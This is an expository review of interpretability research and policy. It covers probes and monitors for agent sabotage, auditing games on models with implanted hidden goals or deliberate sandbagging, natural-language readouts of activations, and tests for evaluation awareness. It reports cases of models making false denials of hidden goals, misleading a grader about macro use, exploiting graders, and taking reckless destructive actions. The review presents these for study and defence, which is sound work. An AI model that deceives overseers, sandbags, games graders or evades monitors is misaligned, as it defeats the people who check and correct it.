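The researchers tested the probes on agents that were given an ordinary task and secret instructions to also carry out a harmful one. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the threshold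 allowed only 1 per cent false alarms. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

This is one of the clearest cases in which a method that reads internals has outperformed one that reads text, and it did so with a fraction of the compute. The comparison somewhat favoured the probes. The text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning, and those built on leading commercial models did worse because their providers blocked many of the requests.

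Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven models from Cooney and colleagues' project and one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest ones with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997. The text alone isn't enough to tell them apart, since models with and without a hidden goal can give the same denial. But a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying that it lied, did about as well on these models, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

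The eighth model showed another limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. One reading is that the model plays a different character for free users, one with no hidden goal to lie about. If so, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would miss the hidden goal.

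### Probes in a deployed product

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model is recognising a harmful plan or making one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probes were developed. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and the best probes performed about as well as a language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

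The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.005, so a probe that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues' new designs instead use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window. They also had a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. It gave little protection against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through.

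The researchers included Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who also co-wrote the survey. The deployment supports the survey's view that shallow methods can help now. It came from the same DeepMind group that had found that ordinary probes worked better than ones built on autoencoders.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In the best-known example, published in March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit it. For example, its training text included the claim that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited supposed errors that the text described but that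 it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned a general goal.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden goal. Three found it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The exercise showed that an audit can uncover a hidden goal, but it couldn't show how much interpretability had contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

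Later games were designed to isolate the value of each tool. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models with implanted behaviours and an AI agent that investigates them. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only used the model's outputs, especially ones in which other language models wrote varied prompts for that model. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations.

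In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors looked for models that underperform on purpose. They didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training a set for each model would have taken too long. The researchers later tried publicly available sparse autoencoders, already knowing which models were underperforming on purpose, and found active latents whose labels suggested deliberate mistakes. They couldn't agree on whether this would have helped the auditors.

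In all these games, researchers put the flaws into the model by training it on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how that training was done, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods, such as activation oracles, describe a model's activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on tests adapted from auditing. The oracles are easy to use because a researcher can ask them whether a model thinks it is being tested.

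The answers are harder to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles' answers are often vague and sometimes made up. Oracles can also infer the original text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

An oracle also needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers about a model's hidden beliefs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, reads an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces the error

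‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

If the text carried no information about *h*, the reconstructor could do no better than predict the average activation. After the researchers trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80 per cent. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the survey, worked on the method at Anthropic.

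The method has already helped to fix a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts mentioned the language long before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

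In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account by showing that the model had computed 491 before it received the calculator's result.

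The verbaliser also invents details. Given a text on Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more often true if they recurred over several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the model's input text. Auditors care about what the model thinks, and nobody can directly check claims about that.

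Critics argue that the training doesn't require true explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

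*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in experiments with artificial data, verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This result rules out codes based on exact wording or the order of paragraphs, but not useful falsehoods, because a false statement about a Korean king is still false in French and can still point the reconstructor towards Korean history.

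Better evidence comes from changing the verbaliser's text and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. So, at least in this case, the text had captured something that affected the model's choice.

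The training objective may also contribute to the invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training. Its alternative, Flow-NLA, predicts the whole range of activations that fit a text instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of unsupported details in three model families without making the texts less informative.

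### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Developers learn little from a safety test if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

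To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the text for any of them indicated a test. If each text had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag about 39 per cent of transcripts. But only 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work were flagged. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method probably picked up the topic rather than any awareness of being tested. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, Anthropic's figures were 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary use of Claude.

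The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic or steered the model's awareness. This is fairly good evidence, though no one can observe the belief itself. One way round this is to train a model with known test awareness, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does. It then asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, swapping the order of the two words in case the oracle is biased towards the last one.

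### What system cards report

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model describing the tests it ran before release, and these cards now regularly include interpretability work. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the company used a sparse autoencoder whose latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also suppressed the model's representations of being tested to see whether it behaved differently. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the information affects behaviour.

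In one case from that audit, a model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The verbaliser's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader.

Anthropic states in its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it knows these actions are transgressive. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show that the model takes the actions because they are wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports from the card for Fable 5 that in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating the grader, about 24 per cent of training runs showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6 per cent showed attempts to exploit it. The awareness affected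 how the model presented its work, but not the code.

Releases that depended on such evidence are harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares the model with Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. Interpretability has helped Anthropic find faulty training data and judge how far it can trust its behavioural tests. These uses fit Cooney and colleagues' weak hope. Their strong hope would have to be met for a release decision to rely on a model's internals to show that the model had no dangerous goal.

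## Predicting behaviour, proving guarantees and learning science from models

Sharkey and colleagues argue that predicting how a model will behave in new situations is difficult, and perhaps impossible, without understanding its internals. They would like researchers to be able to claim that no mechanism in a model would make it deliberately misbehave, an ambition they take from Chris Olah. To show that a model has no dangerous goal, a developer would have to account for everything in it.

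### Listing every mechanism

Enumerative safety is the hope of supporting a claim that a model is safe by listing all of its components and checking that none is dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues think a limited version may be easier to achieve. If developers had a complete list, even rough labels might show them that no component concerned biological weapons. They could then predict that the model probably couldn't help anyone make one. Ruling out all deliberate misbehaviour would take much better descriptions as well as a complete list, because a component that serves a harmful goal may look harmless.

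Either version needs a nearly complete decomposition, since any missing component could be the dangerous one. Sparse dictionaries are poorly suited to this because they tend to miss rare features. Parameter decomposition works better because its components have to add up to the original weights, but nobody has fully decomposed a large model this way.

Even a complete list might not be enough, because dangerous abilities can come from combinations of harmless parts. A model might combine its components for ordinary chemistry, planning and reading laboratory manuals to work out how to make a toxin. An auditor who checked each component's label separately would find nothing wrong. Researchers would have to know how the components work together to rule this out, so even the limited version may need deeper descriptions than the survey suggests.

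Less ambitious predictions are already possible. Sharkey and colleagues cite studies that used a model's internals to predict how likely the model was to hallucinate, or whether it had information about a particular subject. These predictions don't require a full list of the model's components, but they cover only failures that someone has thought to look for.

### Forecasting new abilities

Developers also want to predict when a model will acquire an ability, such as finding security flaws in software. According to the survey, this requires understanding how mechanisms change during training, but most research is on fully trained models.

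Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although researchers disagree about how sudden the changes are. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its accuracy on each step rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who measured only completed tasks would be surprised by the jump, but could have predicted it by tracking accuracy on each step. Interpretability could help identify which steps to track.

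The best-known example is the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which form at about the time that language models get better at using information from earlier in a prompt. Something similar happened in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers used probes to look for human chess concepts at different points in its training. Many became detectable around the time the program's opening play developed rapidly.

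In both cases, researchers found the connection by looking back at a completed training run. To forecast a new ability, they would need a sign that reliably comes before it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a closer example. In 2023, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, to predict that language models would often fail when the order of certain phrases was reversed. A model that has learned "A is B", for instance, may not be able to complete "B is". The researchers were predicting a weakness, though, and a new ability may be harder to predict.

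### Abilities that finetuning hides

A model may also have abilities that it doesn't show. Suppose a developer finetunes a model to refuse questions about explosives. The training could remove the mechanisms that produce the answers, or leave them intact and add something that blocks them. The model would refuse in both cases, so the developer couldn't distinguish between them by testing its behaviour.

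The studies that Sharkey and colleagues cite suggest that blocking is common. Finetuning mostly makes shallow changes to what a model has learned, and simple changes to the model can bring hidden abilities back. In chat models, for example, refusals depend heavily on a single direction in the activations. Further finetuning or interference with that direction can largely undo the safety training. So a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if anyone can download the weights.

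One study found that finetuning improves abilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits. If that holds generally, an auditor who could recognise those circuits could estimate which abilities further training would bring out. But useful abilities often take many steps, and most interpretability research explains how a model predicts a single token.

### What a proof about a network would establish

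Engineers sometimes use mathematical proofs to show that safety-critical software meets its specification. For a neural network, the equivalent is a proof that its outputs have a certain property for every input in a given range. Even if the software running the network were proven to multiply matrices correctly and never crash, the network could still give dangerous answers, because the network's behaviour depends on the numbers in those matrices.

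The simplest way to prove how a network behaves is to run it on every possible input and record the results. This soon becomes impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. If researchers understand how the network works, they may be able to cover many inputs with one argument.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head copies what it attends to, and it attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, so about 41 times as strongly to 40 as to 37.

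Each proof combines a computation on the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Wherever the explanation of the network leaves something out, the proof has to use the worst case. A better explanation therefore gives a higher guaranteed accuracy for the same amount of computation.

One of the proofs relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, Gross and colleagues consider all the sequences that end in 9, have 40 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number from the input, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9. They prove that if the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. Roughly, a mixture of 5 and 12 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So they only have to check sequences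 with at most three different numbers.

Shorter proofs also group together the numbers well below the largest one and assume that the network receives the most harmful of them, so they don't have to check every set of three numbers. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
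| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Group the smaller numbers, without a correction for shared terms | 34.9% | 2 million |

The correction in the table shows how understanding a network can improve a proof. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms that both depend on the largest number in the input. The terms are 10 and −8 for some inputs and 0 and 2 for others, so the lead is always 2 and the network is always right. But a proof that uses the worst value of each term separately gets 0 − 8 = −8, which is too low to show that the network is right. If researchers know that the second term depends almost entirely on the largest number, they can add its average for each such number to the first term before looking for the worst case, which is then 2.

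The second proof in the table takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. However, it still allows for mistakes on about 787,000 inputs. A developer worried about a rare but catastrophic output would need a much stronger guarantee.

### Why the method is hard to extend

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. In these networks, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the head's attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the network produces this pattern by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, they could no longer guarantee any useful accuracy. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suspect there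 is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how researchers could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, the kind of sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the limit after the next is

*K*ε + δ

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify an error and δ is the new error it adds. With *K* = 2, the limit on an early error grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. Part of δ comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so superposition makes proofs harder as well as explanations.

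Proofs may be more useful in the near term for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a proof measures an explanation's accuracy by how close the guarantee is to the true performance, and its simplicity by how short the proof is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites a case where a more detailed explanation of how networks learn group operations gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. Researchers had proposed rival explanations of these networks, and proofs let them compare explanations without relying on a few chosen experiments.

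### Proofs since the survey

Sharkey and colleagues judged that proofs for large, general AI systems were far beyond what the field could do. Such proofs would require understanding a system across its whole range of tasks, and Gross and colleagues had succeeded on a toy network only with great difficulty. Later researchers have extended parts of the approach.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) includes some components that the earlier networks lacked, such as an MLP and normalisation. Its algorithm can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a single-layer transformer, meaning that no added text up to a certain length can change the output. This is stronger than a guarantee about average accuracy because it covers every such addition. However, the proof relies on transformers' general tendency to lose information from individual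 tokens, so it reveals little about the specific mechanisms a model has learned.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad and colleagues search for circuits that provably match the full network throughout a region of inputs, even when the activations outside the circuit vary. This addresses the problem that a circuit's score can depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and Gross and colleagues' approach still work only on small models.

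*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) can be applied to pretrained transformers because it proves a weaker guarantee. It certifies that an internal mechanism, such as an attention head's behaviour, stays the same under all small changes to a given input. Heads that look identical on one input can differ greatly under this test, so it could correct published findings. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that aren't close to the ones examined.

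Gross and colleagues also suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which had funded their work, has since tried this. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than by running the network on sample inputs. This could help with rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss the failure, while a calculation from the weights might not. So far the method applies only to networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything, and its estimates lack the guarantee that a proof provides.

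Another option is to convert a network into a readable program, which engineers could check with the tools they use for ordinary software. Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the survey, have worked on this for simple networks. Researchers would still have to show that the program and the network behave alike. Nobody knows how much of a language model's computation would fit into code of a manageable length. A guarantee about an AI agent would also need a mathematical description of the agent's environment, which may be impossible to write.

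### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Learning science from a model requires a much less complete understanding of it, because researchers can test the ideas they get from it on new data. In microscope AI, they train a network on a large dataset and then study the network to learn about the world. Sharkey and colleagues think current methods already allow some versions of this, and expect deeper insights as decomposition and description improve.

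The survey's first example is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study in which researchers looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't. Tom McGrath, one of the survey's authors, worked on the study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position they studied, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had rejected. They looked for candidate concepts, each a direction *v* in the network's activations *z*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that *v* · *z* was higher for the chosen continuation at every step.

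To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained a student, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new ones. Before training, the student had to agree with the full program on less than 20 per cent of these positions, and this requirement alone eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because their directions fitted human games too well to count as new.

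Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
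| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's defences. It then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. In one line of play, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and gets the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose without the provoked pawn move. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

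The results suggest that the players learned something, but it's less clear what. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have started looking for stranger moves. They compared their AI students with students trained on random AlphaZero positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. They also found it hard to put the concepts into words. The grandmasters may therefore have learned from good examples, as they would from any strong opponent, without anyone understanding the mechanism that produced those examples.

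### Findings in medicine and biology

The best-documented recent finding in medicine comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In June 2026, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Nature* a new visible sign of a high risk of sudden cardiac death. According to Scientific American, they trained an ordinary image-recognition network on more than 440,000 ECGs from about 180,000 Swedish patients, together with death certificates. The network identified about 2.2 per cent of patients as high-risk. Cardiologists had studied ECGs for decades without finding a reliable sign of this risk.

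To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used generative morphing, which the podcast Code & Cure describes. A second network generates realistic heartbeats, and the researchers gradually alter one so that the predicted risk rises, watching what changes. This revealed known warning signs and a new one, a slurring at the end of a particular wave in one of the ECG's standard views. Patient Care Online (2026) notes that doctors shouldn't change their practice yet, because the model still needs prospective studies and randomised trials.

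This is microscope AI as the survey describes it, but the researchers changed the network's input and observed its output without having to decompose the network. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, had co-written an earlier study of judges' decisions that the survey also lists as microscope AI. Neither study would count as a success for mechanistic interpretability under a stricter definition of the field.

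A project by the start-up Goodfire relied more directly on the field's methods, but the evidence is much thinner. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its chemical markings. Another company, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model and found that nine latents accounted for most of its success at this task. All nine tracked fragment length, whereas earlier research on Alzheimer's had concentrated on chemical markings.

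The researchers then built a classifier that used only fragment lengths. They developed it on data from 81 people and tested it on 25 others, where it had an AUC of 0.78. A classifier based on the chemical markings scored 0.55, hardly better than guessing. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the difference could be due to chance. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Its *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks), but it would be more accurate to call it a promising hypothesis.

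Independent tests support such caution. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reported that an autoencoder latent detects viral DNA in bacterial genomes. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for this task, the latent worked cleanly on some genomes but was noisy on others. It scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Models of single cells have also given mixed results. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting from one such model a compact algorithm for how blood cells develop, and describes it as the first competitive algorithm obtained from a foundation model in this way. But *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) warns that finding biological information in a model doesn't show how later predictions use it. *From Observation to Insight* (2026)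 makes the more basic objection that interpretability explains the model, not the world. If a model has learned a false pattern, even a perfect explanation of the model would describe that pattern.

Sharkey and colleagues also thought few scientists could use microscope AI, because it requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied. Automation may reduce this barrier. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to extract features from models of clinical data, then automatically translate them into coded medical concepts and assess their scientific value.

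### The range of models studied

Most of the research Sharkey and colleagues reviewed concerned three families of models: convolutional networks for images, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They worried that researchers might mistake quirks of these families for general facts about neural networks. Methods and conclusions might also not carry over if developers switched to a different design.

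Researchers now apply the same tools to models of DNA, single cells and medical records, but the range of model designs has grown less than the range of subjects. scGPT is a transformer, and the ECG network is convolutional. Most work on language models still uses GPT-style transformers, such as Gemma, Llama and Claude. The narrow range of designs matters less for safety as long as the leading models are transformers too, but it leaves the survey's question about other designs largely open.

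Sharkey and colleagues cite early evidence that some methods transfer from transformers to state space models, which instead carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. But a method can transfer even if it finds different mechanisms in each. Researchers would have to compare several model families on the same task to test the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks tend to learn the same features and circuits.

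## Interpretability in law, policy and lobbying

Regulators have to judge AI models, usually on evidence that the developers chose. Sharkey and colleagues hoped interpretability could give regulators better evidence. They suggested it could improve the safety evaluations and incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires from developers, help explain automated decisions to the people they affect, find copyrighted text that a model has memorised, and help inspectors check compliance with rules or treaties. These uses need very different technical abilities, and simpler evidence is already enough for some of them.

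### Evaluations and incident reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice that explains one way developers can comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could demand information, access or recalls only from 2 August 2026.

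Companies that sign the code promise to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. A developer can do all of these by studying a model's outputs. However, the state of the art changes, and if probes became a normal part of safety testing, signatories would presumably have to use them too.

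Signatories also agree to let outside evaluators see a model's written reasoning, where it exists. This is useful but doesn't replace access to activations. Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed signs that it suspected it was being tested, though this suspicion never appeared in its written reasoning.

After a serious incident, signatories have to report the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, for example, its logs may show which instruction it was following and that nobody had limited its permissions, but not whether the model internally represented the deletion as forbidden. To find that out, investigators would have to trace the action to the mechanisms behind it, and attribution graphs often fail to show those mechanisms.

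The Commission's own experts would also need access to a model's activations or weights to use most interpretability methods. Under the AI Act, they can ask to examine a model through its API, the interface that programmers use to send it requests, or by further technical means, including its source code. An API normally returns only text and sometimes probabilities. The Act's wording seems broad enough to cover activations and weights, but it doesn't list them.

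### Automated decisions, copied text and treaties

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions about them. If that information had to be a faithful account of the mechanism inside a large network, nobody could reliably provide it.

In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company can work this out without interpretability, by changing the inputs and running the system again. Interpretability would add more where this method could miss the real reason. For example, a system might infer someone's gender from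 the wording of a job application, and changing one word at a time might never reveal this.

Copyright owners can also get much of the evidence they need without interpretability. To test whether a model has memorised a passage, a researcher gives it the opening words and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each of the passage's following tokens. If each of the next 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model will reproduce all of them about 61 per cent of the time. At 0.3 per token, the chance is less than one in 10²⁶. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained German song lyrics, after the models had reproduced them in response to simple prompts.

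It is much harder to show that a model does not contain a text. The model may reproduce a passage only after an unusual prompt, just as it can keep an ability that finetuning has hidden. Interpretability would be most useful here, but researchers would need a way to find every place where the weights store the passage. The failed attempts to locate single facts suggest they can't yet do this reliably.

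Treaties would require the most from interpretability. Suppose several countries agreed not to build models that can help make biological weapons. Inspectors could test a model for this ability, but if they found nothing, they might only have used the wrong prompts. To rule the ability out by examining the model's internals, they would need a complete list of its features, as enumerative safety requires, and no such list yet exists for large models. They would also need to know that the weights they inspected were the ones in use, which interpretability can't establish. Inspectors could therefore use interpretability as evidence, but they couldn't yet use it to certify that a country had complied.

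### Andreessen Horowitz's claim

In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sent President Biden an open letter about AI policy. The firm wrote that advocates of safety rules often referred to the "black box" nature of AI models, but that recent advances had "resolved this issue", ensuring the integrity of open-source models. It repeated the claim in written evidence to a UK House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Sharkey and colleagues quote the claim and call it false.

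Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023, writing that the industry had "now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). Neither he nor the firm identified the advances.

The claim supported Casado's argument that public scrutiny of open-source software made overbearing regulation unnecessary. He compared this scrutiny to peer review, since thousands or even millions of people can look for flaws in the code. But programmers can follow a program's source code, while a model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning is mostly unknown. Publishing the weights doesn't let people check a model the way they check software unless somebody has already solved the black-box problem.

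Researchers objected to the claim at once. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. According to the same page, Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. Casado also admitted, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true.

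Despite the public admission, the book's writers knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. The writers are not neutral, since they campaign for strict limits on AI, but the firm has not offered a different account. According to *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline months after retracting it. He and the firm did not respond to a request for comment for the article.

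By then the firm was campaigning against SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It said the bill would make developers prove that their models couldn't possibly be used for certain hazardous purposes, but the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and explicitly didn't require certainty. Lawmakers later lowered the standard to "reasonable care". The firm's two arguments were also hard to reconcile. If researchers had really solved the black-box problem in 2023, developers would have had a much better chance of providing the proof that the firm called an unreasonable demand in 2024.

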